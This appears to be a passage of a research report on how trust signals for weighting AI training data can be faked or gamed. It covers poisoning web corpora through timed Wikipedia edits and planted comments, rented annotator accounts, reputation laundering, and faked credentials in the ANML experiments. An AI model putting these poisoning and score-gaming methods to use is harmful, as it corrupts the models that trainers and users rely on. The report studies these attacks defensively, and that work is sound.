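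The figures are out of date, and the maintainers of six datasets have since added checks that detect whether an image has changed. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still lacked such checks when the team updated it.

Sometimes an attacker needs control for only a few minutes. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers download snapshots of the site, which its operators make twice a month by going through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could estimate when a given article would be copied and edit it just beforehand. Volunteers would then correct the live article, but the snapshot would keep the false version.

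The web comments that Graf and colleagues simulated in their July 2026 study exploit trust in a similar way, without any takeover. The filters judge whole pages, so a hostile commenter benefits from an article that somebody else wrote. Converting the pages to plain text, the step before filtering, preserved 71.9% of the planted comments. Overall, a comment aimed at a random page had a 0.13% chance of entering the training corpus. For comparison, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in that corpus. Advertisements also put a stranger's text on a trusted page, but they failed completely because the crawler's saved copy of the page doesn't include the ad text.

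To succeed, an attacker's text must change the model's behaviour as well as get into the corpus. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short texts favouring one company over a rival. When these texts made up 0.001% of the training data, the largest model preferred the promoted company in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After assistant training on example conversations, the gap narrowed, with scores of 53.6% and 51.3%. Getting such texts into the data therefore looks practical, at least for the one set of filters they tested, but the effect on a finished assistant was slight. On real websites, spam defences might also block some of the comments.

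People also sell and rent out their identities. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) covers 11 marketplaces for established social media accounts. A similar trade exists in accounts on platforms that pay people to write and label training examples for AI companies. AlgorithmWatch investigated this trade in *Scams and Shadow Workers*, looking mainly at accounts on Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI. Outlier checks new workers' identity documents, phone numbers and tax details, and pays much more in some countries than in others. Workers in low-wage countries therefore want accounts that belong to someone in Europe or North America.

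One chat group for this trade had about 1,000 members. A seller there asked an undercover reporter for $70 for a European account, then another $30, and demanded $50 more after receiving both payments. The account never arrived, so the $70 is only an asking price, quite possibly in a scam, and doesn't show what a working account sells for. The practice itself seems real, though. One worker in Kenya told the reporters that the Canadian owner of an account gave him half of what he earned with it, and another person said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.

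AlgorithmWatch reported no poisoned data. The workers wanted wages, and one of them said that poor work gets accounts suspended. But in these cases, a trainer who gave extra weight to verified annotators would be judging one person's work by a check of someone else.

### Earning a reputation and spending it

A patient attacker can earn a good score honestly and then start cheating. Hoffman and colleagues call such participants "traitors". Scores that count old behaviour as much as recent behaviour are the most vulnerable to them.

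A formula that Ye and Steinhardt tried out for their simulated agents makes it possible to work out how much cheating such a score allows. A verifier, itself a small language model, judges whether an agent's reports about others are valid or false, and the agent's reputation is then

**reputation = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + false reports).**

A newcomer with no reports has a reputation of 2/3. After 100 valid reports, its reputation is 102/103, or 0.99. It can then file 50 false reports before its reputation falls back to 102/153, or 2/3. In general, an agent can file half as many false reports as valid ones and still have a reputation no lower than a newcomer's. A group can keep this up for longer by taking turns. Hoffman and colleagues describe an oscillation attack, in which one team cheats while another rebuilds its reputation, and then they swap.

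He et al. describe a GitHub repository that looked like an ordinary machine-learning project and had 197 suspected fake stars. The link to malware did not appear until six months after the repository was created. A year later, 175 of the stars were still there. The owner had apparently bought the stars, but earned stars have the same weakness, because users give them to a repository, not to a particular version of it, and the owner can change the contents afterwards. A dataset that contributors keep updating would also have this problem if its score came from a review of the first release.

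Attackers can mix good and bad contributions all along instead of separating them into a good period and a bad one. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering. Their example is an agent that files one valid report for every two false ones. After 10 valid and 20 false reports, its reputation is 12/33, or 0.36. As the agent continues, its reputation falls towards 1/3 but never below it. An agent whose 30 reports were all false would have a reputation of 2/33, or 0.06, still falling towards zero.

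In Ye and Steinhardt's system, the platform investigates an accused agent once the reputations of its accusers add up to 2/3. The launderer can therefore always trigger an investigation with two reports if it has a reputation of 1/3. Ye and Steinhardt derived this weakness from the formula, which treats valid and false reports symmetrically, and did not separately test agents that follow the strategy. Their remedy is to penalize each further false report more heavily than the last.

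The score of 1/3 is the correct proportion of valid reports, so it is odd to call it fake. But the attacker chooses which contributions are bad. If a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned documents, a contributor with a mediocre but stable reputation may eventually get enough of them into the training data. The calculation also assumes that the verifier catches every false report. A subtly wrong training example that passed the check would count as valid and raise the contributor's reputation, so the attacker could get a higher score than the formula suggests.

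A launderer could instead whitewash, which means returning as a newcomer under a new identity. An agent whose reputation has fallen to 0.36 could nearly double its score this way, but doing so makes sense only if the new identity costs less than the higher score is worth. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations don't allow whitewashing, and they cover reports between agents, not contributions to a training set.

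### Satisfying a certifier that checks little

The easiest way to raise a verification score may be to pass a check that doesn't measure quality. Carlini and colleagues legitimately obtained valid security certificates for all the expired domains they bought. Certificates of this kind show that the applicant controls the domain, and the researchers did control theirs. It would be a mistake to treat the certificate as evidence that the site is still what it was under its previous owner.

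Identity checks have the same limitation. Indicator's *ID-Verified Hot Chicks* reports that marketing companies rent people's LinkedIn profiles, which carry a mark showing that LinkedIn has verified the owner's identity, and use them to send thousands of sales messages. LinkedIn presumably verified the owners correctly, but someone else is writing the messages.

An attacker gains more from passing a weak check when the trainer gives that check more weight. At the midpoints of ANML's suggested ranges, a verified institutional affiliation gives a contributor 2.6 times the weight of one who only vouches for themselves, without anyone looking at the data. If a seal is easy to get, bad suppliers may want it more than good suppliers do.

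### What an attack costs

The best-value route for an attacker depends on more than the price of a star or a domain. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares two routes in federated learning, inventing participants and taking over real ones. Fake participants are cheap, but only compromised ones have real data, which helps the attacker design harmful updates that look ordinary enough to get past the server's defences.

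The cost estimates assume that an attacker can buy control of a hacked device, such as a traffic camera or a router, for $1, and that one device in a hundred already runs the application under attack. A fake participant therefore costs $1. A compromised participant, meaning a hacked device that already runs the application, costs $100 because the attacker has to buy 100 devices to find one. An attack with 100 fake participants costs $100, and one with 100 compromised participants costs $10,000. A hybrid attack with 3 compromised and 97 fake participants costs $300, because the fake ones can run on the other devices bought in the search for the 3 compromised ones. The attacker trains an image generator on data from the 3 compromised devices and gives the synthetic images to the fake participants.

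The table shows how the attacks affected a model that sorts images into ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The attacker controlled 20% of the participants, and the server took the median of the updates for each parameter.

| Attack | Genuine devices taken over | Fake participants | Cost | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake only | 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |
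| Hybrid | 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| Hybrid | 3 | 247 | $300 | 11.7% |
| Hybrid | 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| Compromised only | 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |

The hybrid attack did almost as much damage with three genuine devices as with 200, at less than a fiftieth of the price. Once an attacker has a little real data, taking over more devices adds hardly any damage.

These prices are rough even for home devices, and they don't apply to hospitals or other institutions, where a takeover would presumably cost far more. Mozaffari and colleagues acknowledge that well-protected services such as Google's phone keyboard can keep fake participants out. The server in their experiments used no trust signals, so their prices cover joining the training process, not getting a high score.

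Neither paper calculates how trust signals would affect these attacks, but ANML's suggested values allow a rough estimate. Suppose a compromised participant counted as an established contributor with peer-reviewed data, and a fake one as a newcomer who vouches for themselves. The compromised participant would then have almost seven times the weight. Under weighted sampling, an attacker would need about seven fake participants, costing $7 instead of $1, to match the influence of one compromised participant, which costs $100. Weighted selection would be harder to get around by adding fake participants. If enough honest contributors outranked the newcomers, the trainer would drop all the fake participants' data, however many there were, and the attacker would have to pay for better scores.

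## Can a high score become a sign of low quality?

Once people can buy or borrow a score, its meaning depends on who does so. If half the contributors in a pool are good, and 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones hold a badge, a badge holder has an 80% chance of being good. If faking raises the share of bad contributors with a badge to 60%, that chance drops to 57%. When the share reaches 80%, the badge carries no information, because a badge holder is no more likely to be good than anyone else. Above 80%, the badge becomes a sign of low quality. If 90% of bad contributors hold it, only 47% of badge holders are good.

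Most of the theory and evidence on these outcomes comes from markets, exams and competitions, not from training data.

### Higher stakes, less information

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model people who differ in their natural action (what they would do if nobody rewarded a high score) and their gaming ability (how easily they can raise the score). An observer sees only the score, which depends on both. As the reward for a high score grows, the score reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

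In a follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), the same economists use a simple version of this idea:

**score = quality + stakes × gaming ability**

The stakes are higher when the reward depends more on the score or the score is easier to manipulate. The table shows how the correlation between score and quality changes if quality and gaming ability vary by the same amount. The formula is Frankel and Kartik's, but the numbers were calculated from it for this report.

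| Stakes | Better contributors are better at gaming (correlation +0.5) | No relation (0) | Worse contributors are better at gaming (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.32 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.10 | −0.42 |

The values fall in all three columns. At very high stakes the score measures almost only gaming ability, so its correlation with quality approaches the correlation between gaming ability and quality. Whether a score ends up weak, useless or inverted therefore depends on who is better at gaming it. Frankel and Kartik think a negative relation is plausible for online sellers, because those who pay for fake reviews may also skimp on the product. A negative relation seems at least as plausible for data poisoning, where people with bad data have the strongest reason to fake credentials.

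Higher stakes don't always make a score less useful. *Stakes and Signals* studies a Brazilian standardized test that some students took as a low-stakes school assessment and similar students took as an entrance exam for top universities. It reports that the gap between rich and poor students widened when the stakes were high, which fits the idea that wealthier students prepared for the test. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at university, perhaps because the ability to prepare for an exam is also useful there. Being able to fake a verification badge, however, doesn't help someone label images correctly.

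### Why unequal costs protect a signal

Signalling theory, which goes back to the economist Michael Spence, explains how a score can remain useful when everyone wants a high one. Suppose a badge is worth 30. If it costs a good contributor 10 and a bad one 50, only good contributors will get it. If it costs everyone 10, both kinds will. Spence's condition is that each further step up the scale costs better contributors less than worse ones. When it holds, better contributors can always choose a score that worse ones would find too costly to copy, and the score can reveal quality completely even though everyone is acting strategically.

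Some trust signals are better than others at separating good data from bad. Someone whose labels are right risks little by having an outsider reproduce the dataset, since the check will probably succeed. To pass the same check, an attacker would have to supply good data first or corrupt the checker. Stars on a code-sharing site are a weaker signal because buying one costs the same whatever is in the repository.

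Where the condition fails, Frankel and Kartik prove that a decision-maker does better by giving the score less weight than the data seem to justify. In one example, someone who ignores manipulation gives the score a weight of 1. If they keep re-estimating the weight as people respond, it settles at 0.68, which best fits the resulting data, but the decision-maker does best with a weight of 0.59. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely harms the fit, and it makes the scores more accurate by reducing the incentive to fake. This works only if the decision-maker can commit to the lower weight, because re-estimating it from the more accurate scores would give a higher one.

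### Decay without an attack

Scores also lose information when nobody fakes anything. Kaggle runs data-science competitions and scores entrants' predictions against withheld answers. It awards medals, and members earn the titles Expert, Master and Grandmaster through their lifetime medal counts. *Stranded Credentials* (Yao, 2026) tests how well these credentials predict later results. It covers 197,561 people in 214 competitions between 2018 and 2025, and compares only people who entered the same competition.

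Before the release of ChatGPT, having one medal less than a year old was associated with finishing 10 to 12 percentile points higher than having no medal. An older medal was associated with a difference of only about one or two points. Medals from the past year accounted for 99% of medals' total predictive power before the release and 95% afterwards. Yao doesn't identify a cause, but people's skill or effort may fade, or the tasks and tools may change.

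Capable AI tools weakened lifetime titles as a signal less than ageing did. The titles explained 5.9% of the variation in results within competitions before ChatGPT and 4.7% from 2023 onwards, a drop of about a fifth. Before running the analysis, Yao predicted that medals would lose their value faster with age in the AI era, but the data did not support this.

Medals from upload competitions did lose 82% of their predictive weight. In these competitions entrants submit predictions, whereas in code competitions Kaggle runs their programs on hidden data. Kaggle had been phasing out upload competitions since well before ChatGPT, from 26 in 2016 to 3 in 2024, so few people were winning new upload medals and the existing ones were ageing. Yao attributes about half of the fall to this ageing and a quarter to a loss of value among medals of the same age. A large part of the rest is a residual that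 the method can't assign to either cause.

These are associations on one platform, and Yao could not observe who used AI. Many earlier competitors also stopped entering, and among people who competed in both periods, the weight of upload medals fell only a third as much. Still, the results are a warning about reputation scores that add up a contributor's whole history. In a quarter of the AI-era entries by people with a title, every medal behind the title was more than a year old. Using data from before ChatGPT, Yao fitted an index that gave recent medals more weight, and it predicted later results about 13% better than the titles did. The titles explained only about a twentieth of the variation in results, even though medals are hard to fake because winning one requires good predictions.

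### Rewards tied to the displayed number

The formula above uses one number to describe how the whole score relates to quality, but higher scores can indicate higher quality over most of the scale and lower quality in one part of it. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) shows how this can happen on a platform where sellers are of either high or low quality. Each seller has an honest rating, which buyers would see if there were no manipulation, and higher honest ratings are stronger evidence of high quality. Sellers can pay to display a higher rating. Larger increases cost more, and some sellers can fake more cheaply than others. Buyers understand all this and work out the chance that a seller with a given displayed rating is of high quality, which Nguyen calls the rating's credibility.

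A seller chooses the rating with the highest payoff:

**payoff = reward for the number + demand from informed buyers − cost of faking**

Buyers' demand rises with the credibility of a seller's rating, but rewards such as a badge or better search placement depend only on the displayed number. Sellers therefore keep receiving these rewards even if buyers stop believing the rating. Similarly, a fixed formula that turns trust scores into training weights keeps giving high scores large weights even if the scores are no longer credible.

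Nguyen proves that if a rating earns no larger reward than the one just below it, the higher rating must be more credible. Anyone faking the higher rating could get at least as much, at a lower cost, by settling for the lower one. So nobody would fake the higher rating, and it would keep its honest meaning, while faking could only make the lower rating less credible. Under the model's assumptions, cheap fake reviews are therefore not enough to reverse the order of two neighbouring ratings.

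A reversal requires a jump in the reward. If a large enough reward starts at some threshold, nobody pays to reach a rating below it, so those lower ratings keep their honest meaning. Sellers from all the lower ratings pay to reach the threshold instead. Nguyen gives a sufficient condition for this influx to make the threshold rating less credible than the one just below. When only the top rating earns the reward, the condition is that an honest second-highest rating indicates better-than-average quality. A large enough reward will then make the top rating less credible than the second-highest.

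The table shows the chance that a seller is high-quality at the four highest ratings in Nguyen's numerical example, where ratings run from 4.4 to 5.0 and half of all sellers are high-quality. The reward of 2 in the last row is twice the most a seller could gain from a change in buyers' beliefs.

| Situation | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fakes | 0.517 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.833 |
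| Faking, but no reward for the number | 0.341 | 0.517 | 0.680 | 0.790 |
| Faking, and a reward of 2 for reaching 4.8 | 0.517 | 0.322 | 0.626 | 0.778 |

With the reward, a seller at 4.8 has a 0.322 chance of being of high quality, compared with 0.517 at 4.7. A 4.7 rating again means what it would without faking, because anyone willing to fake now goes on to 4.8. However, only 0.0017% of sellers display 4.7, while 42.3% display 4.8. The numbers are illustrative, and the reversal is a computed result that the theorem does not guarantee, since the example falls outside Nguyen's sufficient condition. The reversal occurs only between 4.7 and 4.8, and ratings of 4.9 and 5.0 are still more credible than 4.8.

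If a trainer used the reward threshold as a cut-off, a high score would still be a sign of high quality, but such a weak one that the filter would be almost useless. Nguyen's parameters imply that about 96% of sellers would end up at 4.8 or higher, and 52% of those would be of high quality, compared with 50% of all sellers. With honest ratings, 48% of sellers would qualify, and 78% of those would be of high quality.

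Weighted selection creates this sort of jump in reward at its cut-off, whereas weighted sampling raises the reward by a similar amount for each increase in the score. When Nguyen tried rewards that rose by an equal amount at each rating, none of the seven rates tested produced a reversal. That suggests selection is more exposed to a reversal than sampling. However, Nguyen's model doesn't include training, and the score needed to be in the top 70% would change as more people faked.

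### When a score carries no information

If Nguyen's platform rewards only the top rating and keeps raising the bonus, nearly every seller ends up displaying 5.0. At a bonus of 16, 93.2% of sellers display it, and 52.5% of those are of high quality. At a bonus of 100, 99.998% display it, and 50.001% of those are of high quality. A rating of 4.9 would still mean an 81% chance of high quality, but buyers would almost never see one. Nguyen proves that when the model has a single equilibrium, as it does in this part of the example, any increase beyond a certain bonus makes the ratings less useful for every decision a buyer might face.

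Patience can have a similar effect. In *Learning from Manipulable Signals*, Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2020) study a principal, such as an investor, who watches a noisy measure of one agent's performance and decides when to end the relationship. The agent can secretly improve the measure at a cost. As both sides become arbitrarily patient, the principal learns nothing useful from the measure. The model also predicts that expected performance often spikes before the relationship ends, so a sudden improvement in someone's record is not necessarily reassuring.

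Both results are limiting cases. At any finite bonus in Nguyen's model, some sellers find faking too expensive, and their ratings still carry information. Strong incentives can push a score toward being completely uninformative, but there is little reason to expect an ordinary reputation system to reach that point.

### Why equal faking costs matter

Nguyen assumes that among sellers with the same honest rating, high and low quality sellers face the same range of faking costs and the same rewards. If a quarter of the sellers with an honest 4.7 fake a higher rating, a quarter of the good sellers and a quarter of the bad ones leave the group. The average quality of those who remain is unchanged, so only sellers arriving from lower ratings dilute the group. Without this assumption, the decision to fake would be evidence about a seller's quality, and the proof that larger bonuses destroy information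 would fail.

If good sellers could raise their ratings more easily than bad ones, ratings would regain some of the lost information, as signalling theory explains. If bad sellers found it easier, or were more willing to do it, faking would concentrate low-quality sellers at the top of the ratings. The evidence Nguyen cites mostly supports the second case. In one study of purchased Amazon reviews, the sellers who bought them mostly sold low-quality products, and a study of Yelp found that restaurants with weak reputations were more likely to post fake praise of themselves.

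### The TRUSTe study

The clearest measured case of inversion involves genuine privacy seals, which TRUSTe sold to websites to display to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal were safer than others, using about half a million of the most visited sites according to a large US internet provider. The safety ratings came from SiteAdvisor, whose software entered a new email address in each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which the paper discloses.

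| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, though nearly 95% of sites with the seal were trustworthy. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. Complex sites might have more ways to fail an automated test, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The association weakened but remained significant.

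Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, which occurs when people know something about themselves that the other party can't see, and an offer attracts the worst of them. Bad drivers, for example, may want more car insurance than good ones. A questionable website has much to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep such sites out. It relied mostly on applicants' own descriptions of their practices, collected fees from the companies it certified, and had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

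The rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, had stricter rules. Applicants needed a satisfactory complaints record at a local bureau, and staff examined them more closely. Edelman concludes that this seal had some positive value, but the evidence is thin. It depends on a count of three untrustworthy sites, where about seven would be expected by chance. That difference is not statistically significant, and neither is the negative estimate among complex sites. It is fairer to say that the stricter seal showed no clear inversion. The seal was also slow to issue, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

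TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study. It said 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and every certified site had to make changes first. It also objected to the use of SiteAdvisor as a benchmark, saying SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe said that of four offending sites Edelman had named, two had left the programme, one had appeared on its member list by mistake, and the last would have to submit its software for a new certification.

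Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the two sites that had left had held their seals for at least eight and thirteen months. The mistaken listing matters more for the statistics, because the study took its data from TRUSTe's list. Edelman found six near-identical sites from the same company on that list. Even if all seven sites were among the 50 untrustworthy ones and none had been certified, the rate would still be 43 in 917, or 4.7%.

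TRUSTe's objection to being judged by SiteAdvisor's tests is partly reasonable, because its rules did not limit spam volume or bundled spyware, so a site could follow them and still fail the tests. But that is a problem for anyone who treats a privacy seal as a general sign of quality. Later evidence also points to weak checking by TRUSTe. The FTC (2015), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

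The decline seems to have been gradual. None of the 28 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 1.8% of members were in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. The 2006 figure is presumably lower than 5.4% because it covers all members, not just the most visited. Edelman had no safety ratings from the earlier years, so these figures come from applying later ratings to old membership lists. The figures fit a pattern in which respectable early members give a seal its reputation and worse sites then benefit from it.

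If a seal is a sign of low quality, the harm it would do to a training set depends on how many sources have it. If a trainer doubled the weight of every site with a TRUSTe seal, effective contamination would rise only from 2.493% to 2.498%, because so few sites had one. Training only on sites with the seal would raise it to 5.4%.

Stricter certifiers might not solve the problem entirely. Pavlovic (2008), in *Dynamics, robustness and fragility of trust*, argues that trust tends to accumulate on a few highly rated participants, because people choose those whom others already trust. Random failures do little harm to such a network, but the few trusted hubs are obvious targets for attack. This doesn't imply that highly trusted participants are worse on average.

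### What inversion requires

Some loss of information is the normal expectation when a score becomes valuable and people can raise it without improving their data. Inversion needs more specific conditions:

- **Bad contributors get high scores more often than good ones.** Faking may cost them less or benefit them more. Good contributors may also not bother to apply for a credential that they don't need.
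- **The incentive to fake is strong enough to outweigh the honest part of the score.** In the right-hand column of the stakes table, worse contributors are better at gaming from the start, yet the score remains positively related to quality until the stakes reach 2.
- **If good and bad contributors face the same faking costs, the reward jumps at a threshold.** In Nguyen's model, a higher rating can't become less credible than its neighbour without a larger reward of its own.
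- **The reward continues after the score has stopped deserving it.** If everyone learned that a seal was worthless, sites would have no reason to buy it. Edelman suggests that seals survive because some users learn slowly or never learn. A trainer who sets the weights once and doesn't check them against the data is in the same position.

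## What happened when faked credentials were tested in training?

The direct evidence comes from Zahn and colleagues' paper on ANML. They tested trust signals that were unreliable by chance and ones that attackers had faked. In both cases, using the signals could produce a worse model than filtering with Krum alone. It is less clear how much worse, because two of their experiments on faking used the same small dataset and got very different results.

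### How the experiments worked

Zahn and colleagues used five datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers often use to test learning algorithms. They tested faked credentials on only two, Wine and Breast Cancer. Wine has 178 examples with 13 measurements each, which the model has to sort into three classes. Breast Cancer has 569 examples, 30 measurements and two classes.

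A typical trial went as follows:

1. The experimenters picked 30% of the training examples and replaced each label with a randomly chosen wrong one.
2. They drew a verification score v and a reputation score r for each example. The range depended on whether the example was good or bad, so nobody actually earned or faked a credential.
3. They computed the Krum-style score q from the gradients, combined it with v and r, and kept the top 70% of examples.
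4. They trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, for 500 passes through the selected data, and measured its error rate on test examples.

They ran the main comparison on Wine 100 times with different random seeds, and most of the other comparisons 30 times.

Keeping the top-ranked 70% of the data suits this attack unusually well, because exactly 30% of the data is bad and a perfect ranking would keep every good example and nothing else. A real trainer wouldn't know the bad share in advance. When Zahn and colleagues raised it to 40% and still kept 70% of the data, ANML's error on Wine rose from 3.8% to 12.1%. Even with a perfect ranking, 10 of every 70 examples kept would have been bad, and that alone would account for an error of about 12%.

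### Multiplying signals or blending them

The simplest version of ANML multiplies the signals q, v and r, leaving out the age factor T. Zahn and colleagues recommend the softmax blend, which averages two sets of proportions, one from q and one from v × r. Softmax turns scores into proportions by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

The table applies both rules to three invented contributors. A and C are honest, but C has weaker credentials. B submits wrong labels and has successfully faked its credentials.

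| | q | v | r | v × r | Product | Share from q | Share from v × r | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.324 | 0.374 | 0.330 | 0.352 |
| B, faker | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.263 | 0.251 | 0.389 | 0.320 |
| C, honest | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.374 | 0.281 | 0.328 |

A trainer who kept the top two would keep the faker, B, under multiplication and drop it under the blend. Under multiplication, the ranking depends on ratios, and B's trust score is 2.6 times C's, which outweighs C's 1.8-fold advantage in q. Under the blend, the ranking depends more on differences, and B's lead of 0.325 in trust is smaller than C's lead of 0.4 in q. The margin is thin enough that the blend would also rank B above C if B's q were 0.6 instead of 0.5.

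Multiplying v and r also amplifies the noise in them. Suppose two contributors both deserve 0.6 on each score, but one is overrated by 25% on both scores and the other is underrated by 25% on both. Their products are 0.56 and 0.20, so one gets 2.8 times the weight of the other when they should get equal weight. Under the top-70% rule, such errors can push honest examples below the cut-off and let bad ones take their places.

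Zahn and colleagues also credit the blend with compressing extreme values. With scores between 0 and 1, no example's blended weight can be more than 2.72 times another's. This limit would matter under weighted sampling, but their experiments used selection, which depends only on the order of the weights, so the change in order probably explains more of the blend's advantage than the flatter weights do.

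Adding has a disadvantage too. *Utility Under Attack* points out about its own ranking formula for stored notes that trust in a weighted sum can offset another signal only up to a limit set by the weights. A very low verification score is therefore less decisive in the blend than in ANML's product.

### Scores that are unreliable but not faked

Zahn and colleagues varied the correlation between v × r and true quality on Wine to find out how accurate the credentials have to be. They tested multiplication in one sweep and the blend in a separate comparison with fewer correlations.

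| Correlation with quality | Error with multiplication | Multiplication against Krum | Blend against Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 21.4% | 85% worse | 5% worse |
| 0.2 | 17.5% | 49% worse | |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 31% worse | 8% better |
| 0.4 | 13.5% | 16% worse | |
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 3% better | 25% better |
| 0.6 | 9.4% | 20% better | |
| 0.7 | 7.0% | 40% better | 45% better |
| 0.8 | 5.8% | 50% better | |
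| 0.9 | 4.1% | 67% better | |
| 1.0 | 3.1% | 74% better | 80% better |

At zero correlation, the credentials are random numbers, and multiplying by them damages a content signal that was working. In the main run on Wine, Krum's selection had cut the share of wrong labels from 30% to about 15%. Judging by the error rates for equal weighting, the 21.4% error with random credentials corresponds to about 26% wrong labels, so the credentials undid most of Krum's filtering. The result was still somewhat better than the 25–26% error that Zahn and colleagues usually got with no defence.

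Zahn and colleagues conclude that quality signals need a correlation above 0.5 to help, but that threshold applies only to multiplication in this setup. On the same data, the blend breaks even at a correlation of about 0.1, estimated by interpolating between its results. The estimates also vary between runs. At zero correlation, multiplication was 79% worse than Krum in the comparison that included the blend and 85% worse in another.

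### Scores that attackers have faked

Zahn and colleagues tested the blend in four scenarios. The last column of the table averages the results for Wine and Breast Cancer.

| Scenario | Verification scores of good contributors | Verification scores of bad contributors | Blend's error against Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reliability | 80% between 0.75 and 0.90 | All between 0.10 and 0.25 | 74.9% lower |
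| Moderate reliability | 70% between 0.70 and 0.85 | 20% between 0.40 and 0.55, the rest low | 62.7% lower |
| Low reliability | 60% between 0.65 and 0.80 | 40% between 0.45 and 0.60 | 34.8% lower |
| Gaming | 55% between 0.50 and 0.70, the rest between 0.30 and 0.50 | 40% between 0.65 and 0.85, the rest low | 13.6% higher |

In the first three scenarios, the best-verified bad contributors score below the well-verified good ones. They score above typical honest contributors only in the gaming scenario. The successful attackers in that scenario also have reputations between 0.60 and 0.80, so their v × r is 0.525 at the midpoints. An honest contributor with a verification score of 0.60 would need a reputation of 0.875 to match that.

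Zahn and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.02 in the gaming scenario. In one place they seem to mean the correlation between credentials and quality, and in another the correlation between credentials and q, which is what ANML's correlation gate measures. Either way, a score with a correlation near zero can still do harm if the fakes rank at the top.

On Wine, the blend's error was 22.9% (± 50.2) higher than Krum's, and on Breast Cancer it was 4.3% (± 20.3) higher. The paper doesn't explain the ± figures, but their size suggests standard deviations across the 30 trials. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 4% to 42% worse on Wine, and from 3% better to 12% worse on Breast Cancer. That is reasonable evidence of some harm on Wine, but hardly any evidence of harm on Breast Cancer.

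Part of the noise comes from the small dataset. If the test set were 30% of Wine, or 53 examples, a Krum error rate of 12% would mean about six mistakes. One more mistake would then raise a trial's error rate by about a sixth.

In a separate test on Wine, Zahn and colleagues compared attackers who only flipped labels with attackers who also faked their credentials:

| Attack | No defence | Krum | Blend |
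|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, low credentials | 29.1% | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| Flipped labels, faked credentials | 29.1% | 9.3% | 20.5% |

Krum's error is the same in both rows because Krum ignores credentials. Faking raised the blend's error from 2.2% to 20.5%, more than twice Krum's, so a trainer who already used Krum would have increased the error by adding credentials. The blend still made about 30% fewer errors than no defence, so it would have helped a trainer who had no content filter.

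Using credentials lowered error by 7.1 percentage points when nobody faked them and raised it by 11.2 points when attackers did. These figures suggest that a trainer choosing between Krum and the blend would get fewer errors on average with the blend if the chance of a faking attack was below about 39%. But that chance isn't fixed, because giving weight to credentials gives attackers a reason to fake them.

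### Why do the two faking tests disagree?

In two tests on Wine, each with 30% attackers and 30 trials, the blend's error was 22.9% higher than Krum's in the first and 120% higher in the second. In their discussion of when ANML can do harm, Zahn and colleagues give only the smaller losses, of 4–23%. They describe the credential faking as the same in both tests, but the reported correlation between credentials and q was about 0.02 in the first, the gaming scenario, and −0.175 in the second.

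The most likely explanation is that more attackers faked their credentials in the second test. For the same set of experiments, Zahn and colleagues give settings for a joint attack that combines faked credentials with disguised gradients. In the joint attack, 60% of attackers faked their credentials, with verification scores between 0.70 and 0.90 and reputations between 0.65 and 0.85. If the credential-only attack used these settings too, it was stronger than the gaming scenario because more attackers faked their credentials and their scores were higher.

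A difference of this size could account for most of the gap. In the earlier calculation with 100 examples, keeping the top 70 left 17% bad data when 12 of the 30 bad examples had faked scores. With 18 faked scores, it would leave 26%. Based on the error rates for equal weighting on Wine, that would raise the model's error from about 13% to about 21%. The 21% is very close to the reported 20.5%, but this is partly luck, because the calculation ignores q and the error with no defence was higher in this test than in the runs that supplied those error rates.

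The baseline differs as well. Krum's error was 9.3% in the second test but around 12% in most of the other Wine runs, and the same absolute increase in error is a larger percentage of a lower baseline. Zahn and colleagues don't give error rates for the gaming scenario. If Krum's error there was about 12%, the blend's was about 15%. The blend's error rates in the two tests would then differ by five or six percentage points, which is still a lot but less dramatic than the difference between 22.9% and 120%.

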